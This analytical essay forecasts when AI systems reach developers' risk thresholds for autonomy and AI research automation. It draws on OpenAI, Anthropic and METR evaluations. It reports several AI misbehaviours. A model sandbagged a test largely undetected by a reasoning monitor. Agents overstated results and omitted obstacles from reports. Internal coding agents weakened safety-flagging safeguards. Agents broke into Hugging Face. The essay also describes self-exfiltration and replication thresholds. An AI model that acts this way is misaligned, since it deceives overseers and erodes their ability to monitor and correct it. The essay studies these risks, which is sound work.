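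The difference in speed looks partly real. The flat knowledge scores in biology are weak evidence, because they may already be near the tests' maximum. The slow progress on design and the sharp rise on FrontierCyber are better evidence. But the comparison covers only one pair of models over eight weeks, and OpenAI may have put more effort into cyber skills, or the coding skills behind them, during that time. A later model trained on more biology data could reverse the pattern.

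### What a lag says about a third domain

Even if ability in every domain depends only on general capability, we cannot infer from the lag between the biology and cyber warnings where the self-improvement threshold lies, how high AI research ability started, or how fast that ability rises with general capability.

The 203-day lag between the biological and cyber dates barely limits estimates of how widely threshold dates are spread. If the dates on which models cross the High thresholds follow a bell curve around a common date, the lag is compatible, at 90% confidence, with a standard deviation anywhere from 73 days to more than six years. Adding the self-improvement date, 285 days after cyber, narrows this range to between 142 days and about three years, which is still wide.

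AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments on computers, so its progress probably tracks cyber more closely than biology. The release that raised Astra's hacking scores also made it better at debugging research experiments, though not enough for a High rating. If AI research does track cyber more closely, the date of the biology flag is less useful than the date of the cyber flag, but equal-gap extrapolation gives both dates equal influence over the size of the gap.

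General capability is more useful for revising a forecast than for making one from the lag between biological and cyber warnings. If a forecaster has already used research tests to estimate when self-improvement will arrive, and frontier models begin improving twice as fast across many domains, it makes sense to move that estimate earlier. A jump only in exploit writing would justify a much smaller change.

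## Autonomous operation

A forecast of when AI becomes autonomous needs an event to predict, and developers have described several different ones. In its first framework, OpenAI had a category called Model Autonomy with four tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly asks for them |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or finishing a freelance job; or write code to a clear specification in a small practice project |
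| High | Do open-ended, new machine learning work in a company's real codebase, as a significant step toward self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive at a profit and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction; or get its own files out past current security; or do AI research entirely by itself |

A model can qualify as Medium or Critical for autonomy in more than one way, so the rating alone doesn't show which ability it had. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium in January 2025 because of its coding and research engineering, which doesn't indicate whether it could acquire resources. That rating is the only entry for autonomy in the dated record.

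The High tier covered only machine learning work, so a model could run a business alone for a year without reaching it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought OpenAI had set this tier too high. If OpenAI had kept the tier, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have qualified by November 2026, when the company rated it High in self-improvement. An earlier model might have qualified too, since OpenAI's example of High autonomy was a single code change that trains a new model to edit code better.

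### Definitions without dates

OpenAI broke up its Model Autonomy category in April 2025. It now tracks a risk closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI split the rest of Model Autonomy into two research categories with no High or Critical tiers, because it didn't think its account of how they could cause harm was mature enough.

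One of these, Long-range Autonomy, is the ability to carry out a High-level threat from another category, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction. The required length of the series depends on the attack, so this ability has no fixed level.

The other, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, pay for its own operations and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. The model must do this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, so one that paid for its servers by breaking into banks would fall under cyber. OpenAI planned to start tracking this risk, but its system card for GPT-6.2 still has only three tracked categories, which are biology, cyber and self-improvement.

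OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has tiers for loss of control. A model at the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and can acquire resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

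The middle tier shows how hard it would be to date such an event. It requires a model to match a human expert on long, complex tasks and to reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test without getting caught, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But when Astra had to solve hard math problems secretly during coding work, a monitor that also had access to its actions caught it every time. Given these results, a committee could reasonably decide either way on whether Astra meets the monitoring requirement.

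Anthropic includes autonomy in its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

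Reliance and access depend on how people use a system. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model control of its training systems, even if the model had not improved, so no scale of general capability can predict the date. Google DeepMind's closest level covers stealth and awareness of surroundings rather than long unsupervised work. The dated record contains no autonomy flag from either company.

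### Does autonomy have to follow cyber?

It seems natural to expect autonomy after cyber, since hacking is one skill and looking after oneself in the world takes many. But OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold already includes some autonomy. In its August statement on Astra, OpenAI gives two ways to meet it. A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention," or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Both require hacking skill and the ability to work alone, so:

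date of Critical cyber = the later of (date of sufficient hacking skill, date of working alone at hacking)

Models must therefore be able to hack autonomously by the time they reach Critical cyber. If OpenAI's firm flag of 1 September 2026 was right, they had this kind of autonomy by then. They may have had some of it by February, when OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability, because one way to reach that threshold is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

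The other Critical thresholds also overlap with autonomy. Critical self-improvement means fully automated AI research. A model can reach Critical in biology by carrying out every step of making a biological threat without human help, though it can also reach it by helping an expert design a dangerous new threat, which requires no autonomy.

Some kinds of autonomy probably require strong cyber skills. For a model, copying itself out of a company with good security is largely a hacking task. But a model could in principle run an online shop or reach OpenAI's replication category, which excludes hacking by definition, before it has those skills.

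### Twelve to 29 hours alone

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested how well it could pursue a hard goal by itself. Experts asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, and gave it the source code, common research tools and web access. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised only for safety and to validate the results, and OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research. Astra succeeded on one target within 12 hours and on another after 29.

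The experts then found that the version Astra had defeated in 29 hours lacked some of the finished product's protections. They asked it to adapt its work to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. This second success makes the result much more convincing. But the experts were still contributing, by noticing that the first result didn't settle the question and setting the next goal. They had supplied the software, so the mistake wasn't Astra's, but an agent working alone in the world would need to catch problems like that itself.

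These hours are Astra's running time, so they can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. With 64 subagents, a 29-hour run could include as many as 1,856 agent-hours, close to a person's work-year, but nobody timed human specialists on the same problem. OpenAI also describes only two targets in detail, which is enough to show that Astra can do this kind of work but too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

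OpenAI cited Astra's "ability to act autonomously," along with its cyber skills, as a reason for requiring safeguards even inside the company. This is the closest OpenAI has come to flagging a model for autonomy since 2025, although it didn't assign Astra a tier.

OpenAI had a model that could work alone for long periods before Astra. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed for this purpose, which had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by about 20 May. OpenAI writes that such models can act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. The company therefore had a model with one important part of autonomy more than three months before its firm Critical cyber flag. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is further evidence that agents can keep pursuing a goal without supervision.

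### Long runs and small mistakes

An agent can be very persistent without being reliable. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and had to train the internal model to remember them better. It also paused access to the model after seeing unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. When it restored access, it added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, so a person could again step in.

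OpenAI later replayed some of the model's work with the new safeguards in place. In one case every command was hanging, and the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI judged this a low-severity incident, which seems fair when someone can restart the machine, but an agent with no one to help it might not recover.

Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks point to the same weakness. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten tests at least once, but its average success rate was only 59%. The first figure is more relevant if a person can restart the agent after a failure, and the second if the agent gets only one attempt.

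Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened operating system. Both findings could be right, since Irregular kept its tests off the public internet and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. The disagreement matters because the claim that models had this kind of autonomy by 1 September depends on the Critical cyber rating.

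Other independent evidence is incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not finish its tests of the model as an agent. On ordinary office work, all the models in Hong's comparison fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

METR's curve roughly shows how far reliability trails ability. Extending the February curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about nine seconds, compared with 14.5 hours at 50%. That gap is about 12.6 doublings, or four and a half years at 131 days per doubling.

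That calculation is probably too pessimistic. The curve has little data behind it at 99%, and a few badly designed tasks would make any model look unreliable. Agents in real projects can also check their work and try again. But the calculation shows why someone who sees a model finish a 29-hour project should be careful about predicting that it will soon run a company.

### Staying in business

OpenAI's original Critical tier included surviving at a profit. An agent that supports itself by doing paid jobs has to meet this condition:

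success rate × payment per job > running cost per hour × hours per job

Suppose an agent costs $12 an hour to run and takes ten hours to do a job that pays $200. It breaks even if it succeeds 60% of the time. If many people start using the same model for the same work and the payment falls to $130, the agent needs to succeed 92% of the time. An unchanged model could therefore meet the threshold one month and miss it the next.

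A threshold for escaping "under current prevailing security" also moves as defenses change. OpenAI encrypted Astra's files and restricted access to them in response to the model's cyber skills, so a model that could have copied itself out in July might have failed in September. These thresholds depend on prices and defenses as well as the model, and a single capability scale leaves both out.

An agent also has to avoid mistakes it can't undo. For a 90% chance of lasting a year, its risk of a fatal mistake has to be below about 0.03% a day, or roughly one in 3,500 days. If it can recover from 99% of its mistakes, it can make one about every five weeks and still have that chance. Learning to recover from errors might therefore do more for long-term survival than a large improvement in accuracy.

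A few runs of a day or so can't establish a failure rate that low. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need about 10,000 agent-days without a fatal mistake, which is possible but would take roughly 350 agents running for a month. In late September, OpenAI added details about "dots," always-on agents powered by Astra, to its system card. A product like that could produce a lot of data on long runs, but the data would be hard to interpret because users can help the agents when something goes wrong.

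### Which date could the lag predict?

The main candidates for an autonomy date are:

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medium model autonomy | 31 January 2025 | Flag for o3-mini |
| Long unattended work on a research problem | About 20 May 2026 | Result from an internal OpenAI model |
| Critical cyber, which includes working alone | 1 September 2026 | Firm flag for GPT-6 Astra |
| "AGI era" | 3 September 2026 | Remark at a press briefing |
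| Always-on agents | 29 September 2026 | Addition to a system card |
| High self-improvement, close to the old High autonomy | 17 November 2026 | Flag for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems | None | – |
| Self-sustaining operation | None | – |

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the beginning of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Yet OpenAI's system card, published the same day, rated Astra below High in self-improvement. By OpenAI's definition, that means Astra's impact was less than that of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "most" work leaves room for exceptions, but the press briefing is a poor substitute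 for a formal warning that a model has reached a threshold.

Equal-gap extrapolation gave 27 August 2026 as the date for self-improvement. That was 82 days too early for the self-improvement flag, but only five days before the firm Critical cyber flag and a week before the AGI announcement, so someone using the method could claim a success.

I don't think the closer match is meaningful.

Anyone who chooses the event afterward can pick from five candidates in 2026. A random date between the High flags for cyber and self-improvement would have about a 59% chance of falling within 30 days of at least one of the five. It is also strange to count the Critical cyber flag as the next domain after cyber, since it covers the same domain.

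"The autonomy threshold" therefore covers several levels of capability that arrive at different times. By 1 September 2026, AI systems could work alone for about a day on a well-defined computer task. The evidence for this is the lab runs themselves, not the lag between biological and cyber warnings. The next level, working alone for weeks, has been partly reached by at least one internal model, which still needed close monitoring. Self-sustaining operation has not been flagged, and there is no agreed test for it.

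The lag between the biological and cyber warnings doesn't support even a rough date for self-sustaining operation. A forecaster who wants a date would do better to choose a specific task, such as running a small online business for six months without help, and track how often agents fail at it and how often they recover.

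## AI research automation

Autonomous operation has no agreed threshold, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined at least one for AI research. These thresholds are set at very different levels, and the one OpenAI's models reached in November 2026 is probably the lowest.

### What each company would count

| Threshold | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with 2024 |
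| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Plausibly make capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
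| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost |

OpenAI gives the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time. The Google DeepMind entries use the company's 2025 wording, and its April 2026 revision kept two Critical levels.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed its definitions before the November flag. In June 2026, METR was still judging GPT-5.6 Sol against version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rework in August, but its November system card uses the same category and tiers.

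Anthropic's threshold has changed much more. In 2024 the company set it at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current version is about the pace of progress and doesn't mention any particular job.

### The distance from High to Critical

A simple model gives a rough idea of the distance. Suppose a company's computing power is fixed and the speed of its research depends on its labor:

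speed = labor^a

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when extra labor helps more. On a generous reading of OpenAI's High threshold, every researcher gets an assistant as useful as another researcher, which doubles labor. The table shows the resulting speed, and how much labor the company would need to double its speed (Anthropic's threshold) or multiply it by five (OpenAI's Critical threshold).

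| a | Speed at High | Labor needed for double speed | Labor needed for five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 10 times | 214 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |

Nobody knows the right value of a, and it probably changes as AI takes over more of the work. But in all three cases, to reach Critical, a company at High must multiply its labor by much more than it already has. In the middle case, it has doubled its labor and must multiply it by another 12.5.

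More computing power would reduce the labor needed to reach Critical. If a company at a = 0.5 has four times the computing power it had in 2024, and computing power counts as much as labor, it needs only about six times the labor to work five times as fast. That makes Critical harder to judge. OpenAI compares the pace with 2024 but also requires the model to be the cause, so someone has to decide how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from new data centers.

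### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI has used five tests to assess self-improvement since GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes them in the system card for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs resolved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed against a baseline |
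| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster on one processor | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open-source model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | Share of the gap to a professionally tuned version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

On the NanoGPT test, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model in about 28% of the baseline time, or 3.6 times as fast. On PostTrainBench Lite, if the original model gets 20% on a math benchmark and the professionally tuned version gets 60%, an agent that raises the original to 50% has closed three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

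OpenAI gives debugging the most attention because a bug can waste computing power and delay an experiment for days. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which is still below the indicative threshold for High.

The test has only 41 bugs, so each one changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. A model that fixes 32 of them could have a true success rate on similar bugs from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 85%, for example, GPT-6 Astra would have needed to fix three more. The 75 days between Astra and the flagged model may therefore reflect only a small difference in ability, at least on this test.

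OpenAI also expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, because it involves searching through a lot of information but doesn't require building anything new. A high debugging score would be an early sign of research ability, but a model could get one while still being poor at other research skills. OpenAI notes that tuning a small training run, as in the NanoGPT test, doesn't demonstrate that a model could design and operate a frontier one.

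The High threshold describes a model's effect on a whole research staff, which none of the five tests measures directly. That effect depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do, so OpenAI's committee has to use judgment to estimate it from the test results.

### Why Astra passed and Sol did not

In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess whether a model reaches High in self-improvement from those it includes only for information. It therefore based GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating, and Sol's lower one, on a selected set of its tests.

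Mowshowitz found Astra's rating unsurprising given its underlying abilities, and credited OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging." The model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. If it held back, its real ability is higher than its scores indicate. Holding back can't undo a High rating it has already received, but it could delay a Critical one.

Sol probably fell short of the AI research threshold because it is the weaker model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. But Sol meets the Critical threshold for cyber, so it can break into well-protected systems on its own even though it is a less useful research assistant than a mid-career engineer.

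One plausible explanation is that hacking gives much clearer feedback than research. A research bug often produces a result that looks reasonable but is wrong, and a model won't look for the bug unless it has some idea of what the experiment should have shown. If this is right, hacking ability is a worse guide to research ability than their shared reliance on code would suggest.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

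OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also includes data on how the company's own researchers use AI. In it, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three days before the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated below High, so an intern in this sense ranks below the assistant that High describes.

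By mid-August, three months before the flag, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Counting hours alone, that is the equivalent of about three assistants per researcher. Hours are a poor measure, though, because an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds eight hours to the total without advancing the research.

Changes in how people get help are more convincing. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another human-run channel. Helping colleagues with these problems is part of a research engineer's work.

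OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*, has newer figures on agents' success rates, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

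The main strength of these estimates is that they are based on real work, but this is also their main weakness, because researchers choose what to delegate. If researchers learned between March and October which tasks agents are good at and stopped assigning the others, the success rate would have risen even if the models had not changed. If they instead began delegating harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement. OpenAI cautions that it can't separate these effects from changes in capability. In the September report, it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

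Success also varies greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Serving code matters for research as well as for products. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, runs the model an enormous number of times, so slow serving code slows experiments.

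Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development." That is compatible with a High rating, whose definition allows for an assistant that needs supervision, so unassisted success rates are more relevant to Critical.

### How much faster the research goes

One result from the November report comes close to measuring High directly. The median researcher surveyed said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents add the equivalent of about two thirds of a colleague per researcher, which isn't far from one assistant each.

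This answer is limited evidence because people are bad at answering hypothetical questions about losing colleagues, and the comparison is with an average teammate rather than a mid-career engineer. The same researchers would give up only 30% of their computing power. Still, the answer suggests that High was a reasonable rating and that OpenAI's researchers were far from Critical.

Use is also very uneven. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower, but such figures would matter for Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires costs similar to those of a human team.

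Output is harder to measure than spending. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model tried.

That result assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when agents write most of it. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. METR (2026) wrote in a separate July note that code production is difficult to map to research productivity.

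Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would not meet Anthropic's threshold, because that threshold concerns the pace of progress. In the simple model above, doubling labor makes research 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic would need 2.7 to 10 times the labor to double its pace.

METR reports that four of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Replacing an entry-level researcher is close to Anthropic's old threshold, and most respondents did not think the model could do it.

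Epoch AI looked for the same effect in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours. This is good evidence that some people have extraordinarily productive days, but the estimates came from AI models, and building a coding product isn't the same as doing research.

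### When agents have to invent something

Most of these measures cover work that a person has already defined. The Critical threshold also requires AI to decide what is worth trying, which two studies from 2026 examined more directly.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

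The test is valuable because it has a known answer that the models couldn't look up. This also makes it very difficult to repeat, since every new generation of models needs a discovery that nobody has published, and the supply of those is limited. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. The test also covers only one method, and the 15% result comes from a model two flagships older than the one OpenAI flagged.

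In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the questions' original authors rejected both results.

Two rejections are too few to establish a failure rate, since an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in 20. The study is more informative about where the agents failed. They could build and run everything, but the experts still didn't accept the results. Together with the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test, this suggests that models from mid-2026 had a serious weakness in judging their own results.

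Some older evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four record-setting entries credited an AI agent alongside a human. In April, METR (2026) described the agents' contributions as relatively shallow. All four agents were systems that teams had built for this kind of research, rather than ordinary coding assistants.

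AI seems able to have original ideas, since an internal OpenAI model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by May. But mathematicians can check a proof once it is written down, whereas a new training method might look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and finding out can cost millions of dollars. Models may lack cheap, trustworthy feedback more than they lack ideas.

### A threshold that trips late

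The Critical definition is problematic because it includes a fivefold speed-up that OpenAI itself labels a lagging indicator, meaning one that appears only after the thing it is supposed to indicate. The speed-up also has to last several months.

Suppose OpenAI's models reach that pace and produce a generation every four weeks. If "several months" means 12 weeks, the company will have finished three more generations by the time it meets the condition. Those generations would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI requires Critical safeguards during development, but by this measure much of the development they were meant to cover would have happened before the condition was met.

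Another problem with measuring in calendar time is that safety pauses lower the measured speed-up. If a generation takes four weeks and the company then adds a two-week pause, like the one after the Hugging Face break-in, the cycle takes six weeks and the speed-up falls from five times to 3.3. The models would be just as capable, but they would no longer meet the condition. A company that pauses for safety would therefore reach the threshold later than one that has the same models but doesn't pause.

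Outsiders can't measure the speed-up either. They see launch dates, which don't show when a model finished training or how much of the work humans did. OpenAI decides what counts as a generation, what the 2024 pace was and how much of the change AI caused. It also has a reason to delay a Critical rating, which would restrict the research itself.

OpenAI's best reply is that its definition of Critical includes a leading indicator, because a superhuman research-scientist agent would be enough on its own, even before AI research speeds up. The company could also issue a precautionary warning during development, as it did for cyber.

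That answers much of the objection, provided that OpenAI can recognize such an agent. The five tests in the GPT-6 Astra card can't identify one. Their indicative thresholds are for High, and a perfect score on 41 old bugs wouldn't show that a model is a superhuman scientist. A better test might resemble Epoch AI's, but use many unpublished discoveries instead of one and compare the model with strong human teams given the same time and computing power.

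METR, an outside evaluator, also made its own judgment of whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the threshold, though partly from scores that OpenAI had shared. Outside evaluators can make this judgment while models are clearly short of the threshold. For a model closer to it, METR would need records of who did what on OpenAI's internal projects.

OpenAI has proposed requiring AI companies to track and publish their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. It repeated the proposal in November. If companies published the same measures every few months, outsiders could at least see a speed-up begin. Without such a rule, OpenAI can stop publishing at any time.

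### The parts that still need people

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases, and OpenAI used them in its September report. The recent evidence on each is uneven:

| Phase | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write |
| Design methods | 15% and 2% of the gain from a human training method |
| Build code and data | 25% unaided success on code for running and serving models |
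| Run experiments | 79% unaided success at monitoring training runs |
| Analyze results | 32 of 41 research bugs fixed, but overstated findings in Epoch AI's test |
| Communicate | GPT-6.2 models omit known obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did |

Agents do best at watching runs and finding faults, and worst at deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. Researchers use them little for planning, possibly because they prefer to do it themselves rather than because agents plan badly. But people also regularly have to intervene in ordinary tasks. From early 2026 to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one intervention.

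How far people can trust AI agents also limits research automation. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. If agents sometimes do this, or leave obstacles out of their reports, someone has to check their work, and the time this takes grows with how much they produce.

A standard result from computing shows how much these remaining parts matter. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, and the rest takes as long as before:

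speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that still runs at the old pace

For research to go five times as fast, the share of the time that AI doesn't speed up has to fall to 20% if AI does its part instantly, or to 11% if AI does its part ten times as fast as people. That share includes time spent waiting for computers as well as human work. A three-week training run takes just as long however capable the agent that starts it, and would use up most of a four-week generation unless the company ran several at once.

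The formula also shows why High is a poor milestone on the way to Critical: the same amount of automation raises speed much more near the end. Cutting the slow share from 80% to 60% raises the speed from 1.25 times to 1.67 times, while cutting it from 40% to 20% raises it from 2.5 times to five times. A company could stay somewhat above High for a long time because its agents can't choose good experiments, then speed up very quickly once they can.

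Agents are already good at debugging and monitoring, so more progress on those tasks would be weak evidence of how close agents are to the Critical threshold. Progress on planning, inventing methods and judging results would be much stronger evidence, as would the rate at which agents finish long projects without help. In October that rate was 35% for tasks of up to one working day, whereas a new model generation takes many people months of work.

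## Whether gaps shorten or lengthen as general capability rises

If AI speeds up AI research, the gaps between flags should shorten, as long as the capability distance between thresholds stays the same. The gaps could lengthen if later thresholds are farther apart or if progress slows on the way to them.

### Several ways to speed up

Suppose a series of thresholds is evenly spaced and each one takes 203 days to reach from the last. At METR's 131-day doubling time, that is 1.55 doublings of task length. The effect of faster growth on the next lags depends on how the growth speeds up:

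| Growth | First lag | Second lag | Third lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 203 days | 203 days | 203 days |
| One-time jump worth one doubling, during the second lag | 203 days | 72 days | 203 days |
| Speed doubles once, after the first lag | 203 days | 102 days | 102 days |
| Speed doubles after every lag | 203 days | 102 days | 51 days |

Lags keep shrinking only in the last row. A forecaster who has seen one short lag can't tell which of the bottom three rows is right, and those rows give very different dates for the next threshold.

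The main reason to expect continuing compression is that better models could speed up research, which would produce better models sooner. But improvements also tend to get harder to find. Let m be the factor by which each doubling of task length speeds up research, and d the factor by which the next doubling takes more work than the last. Then:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × d ÷ m

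If m is 1.3 and d is 1.2, the two doublings after a 131-day doubling take 121 and 112 days. If m is 1.2 and d is 1.3, they take 142 and 154 days. Progress can therefore slow down even as AI contributes more to research every year, if the difficulty grows faster than AI's contribution.

### Anthropic's faster pace

The most direct evidence on whether gaps shorten or lengthen comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and is confident that faster growth in computing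 power doesn't explain this.

At twice the earlier pace, a 203-day lag would shrink to 102 days. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, so the lag could be between 70 and 185 days. When METR includes models from other companies, the estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace, which would make the lag 145 days.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That suggests m is larger than d for now, at least at one company. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

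A simpler explanation for the faster pace is that Anthropic may have been late in getting the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread of short posts that has since grown to cover METR's report, points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar change in 2024. Their progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and the new pace then stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's progress also sped up once, doubling in pace in late 2025. Nobody attributed the 2024 change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough.

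This explanation fits the public data well. It would put Anthropic in the third row of the table, where lags halve once and then stay the same, while feedback from AI research would put it in the fourth. The two explanations should be easy to tell apart by late 2027, when Anthropic will either still be moving at about twice its old pace or have sped up again.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which showed a larger acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February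 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability that a new model typically gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

The multiple depends on how one fits the trend. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish AI news site Techkoll.

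If thresholds were fixed points on the loss curve, a sevenfold acceleration would cut a 203-day lag to 29 days. OpenAI's next lag was 285 days, even though almost all of it came after the break in the trend. On METR's trend lines, loss fell by about 0.012 between the biology and cyber flags and by about 0.12 between the cyber and self-improvement flags. The second gap would be ten times the first when measured by loss, but it is only 1.4 times the first when measured by task length at a constant doubling time. Both measures are supposed to track general progress, so this disagreement is a strong sign that loss can't be converted directly into thresholds.

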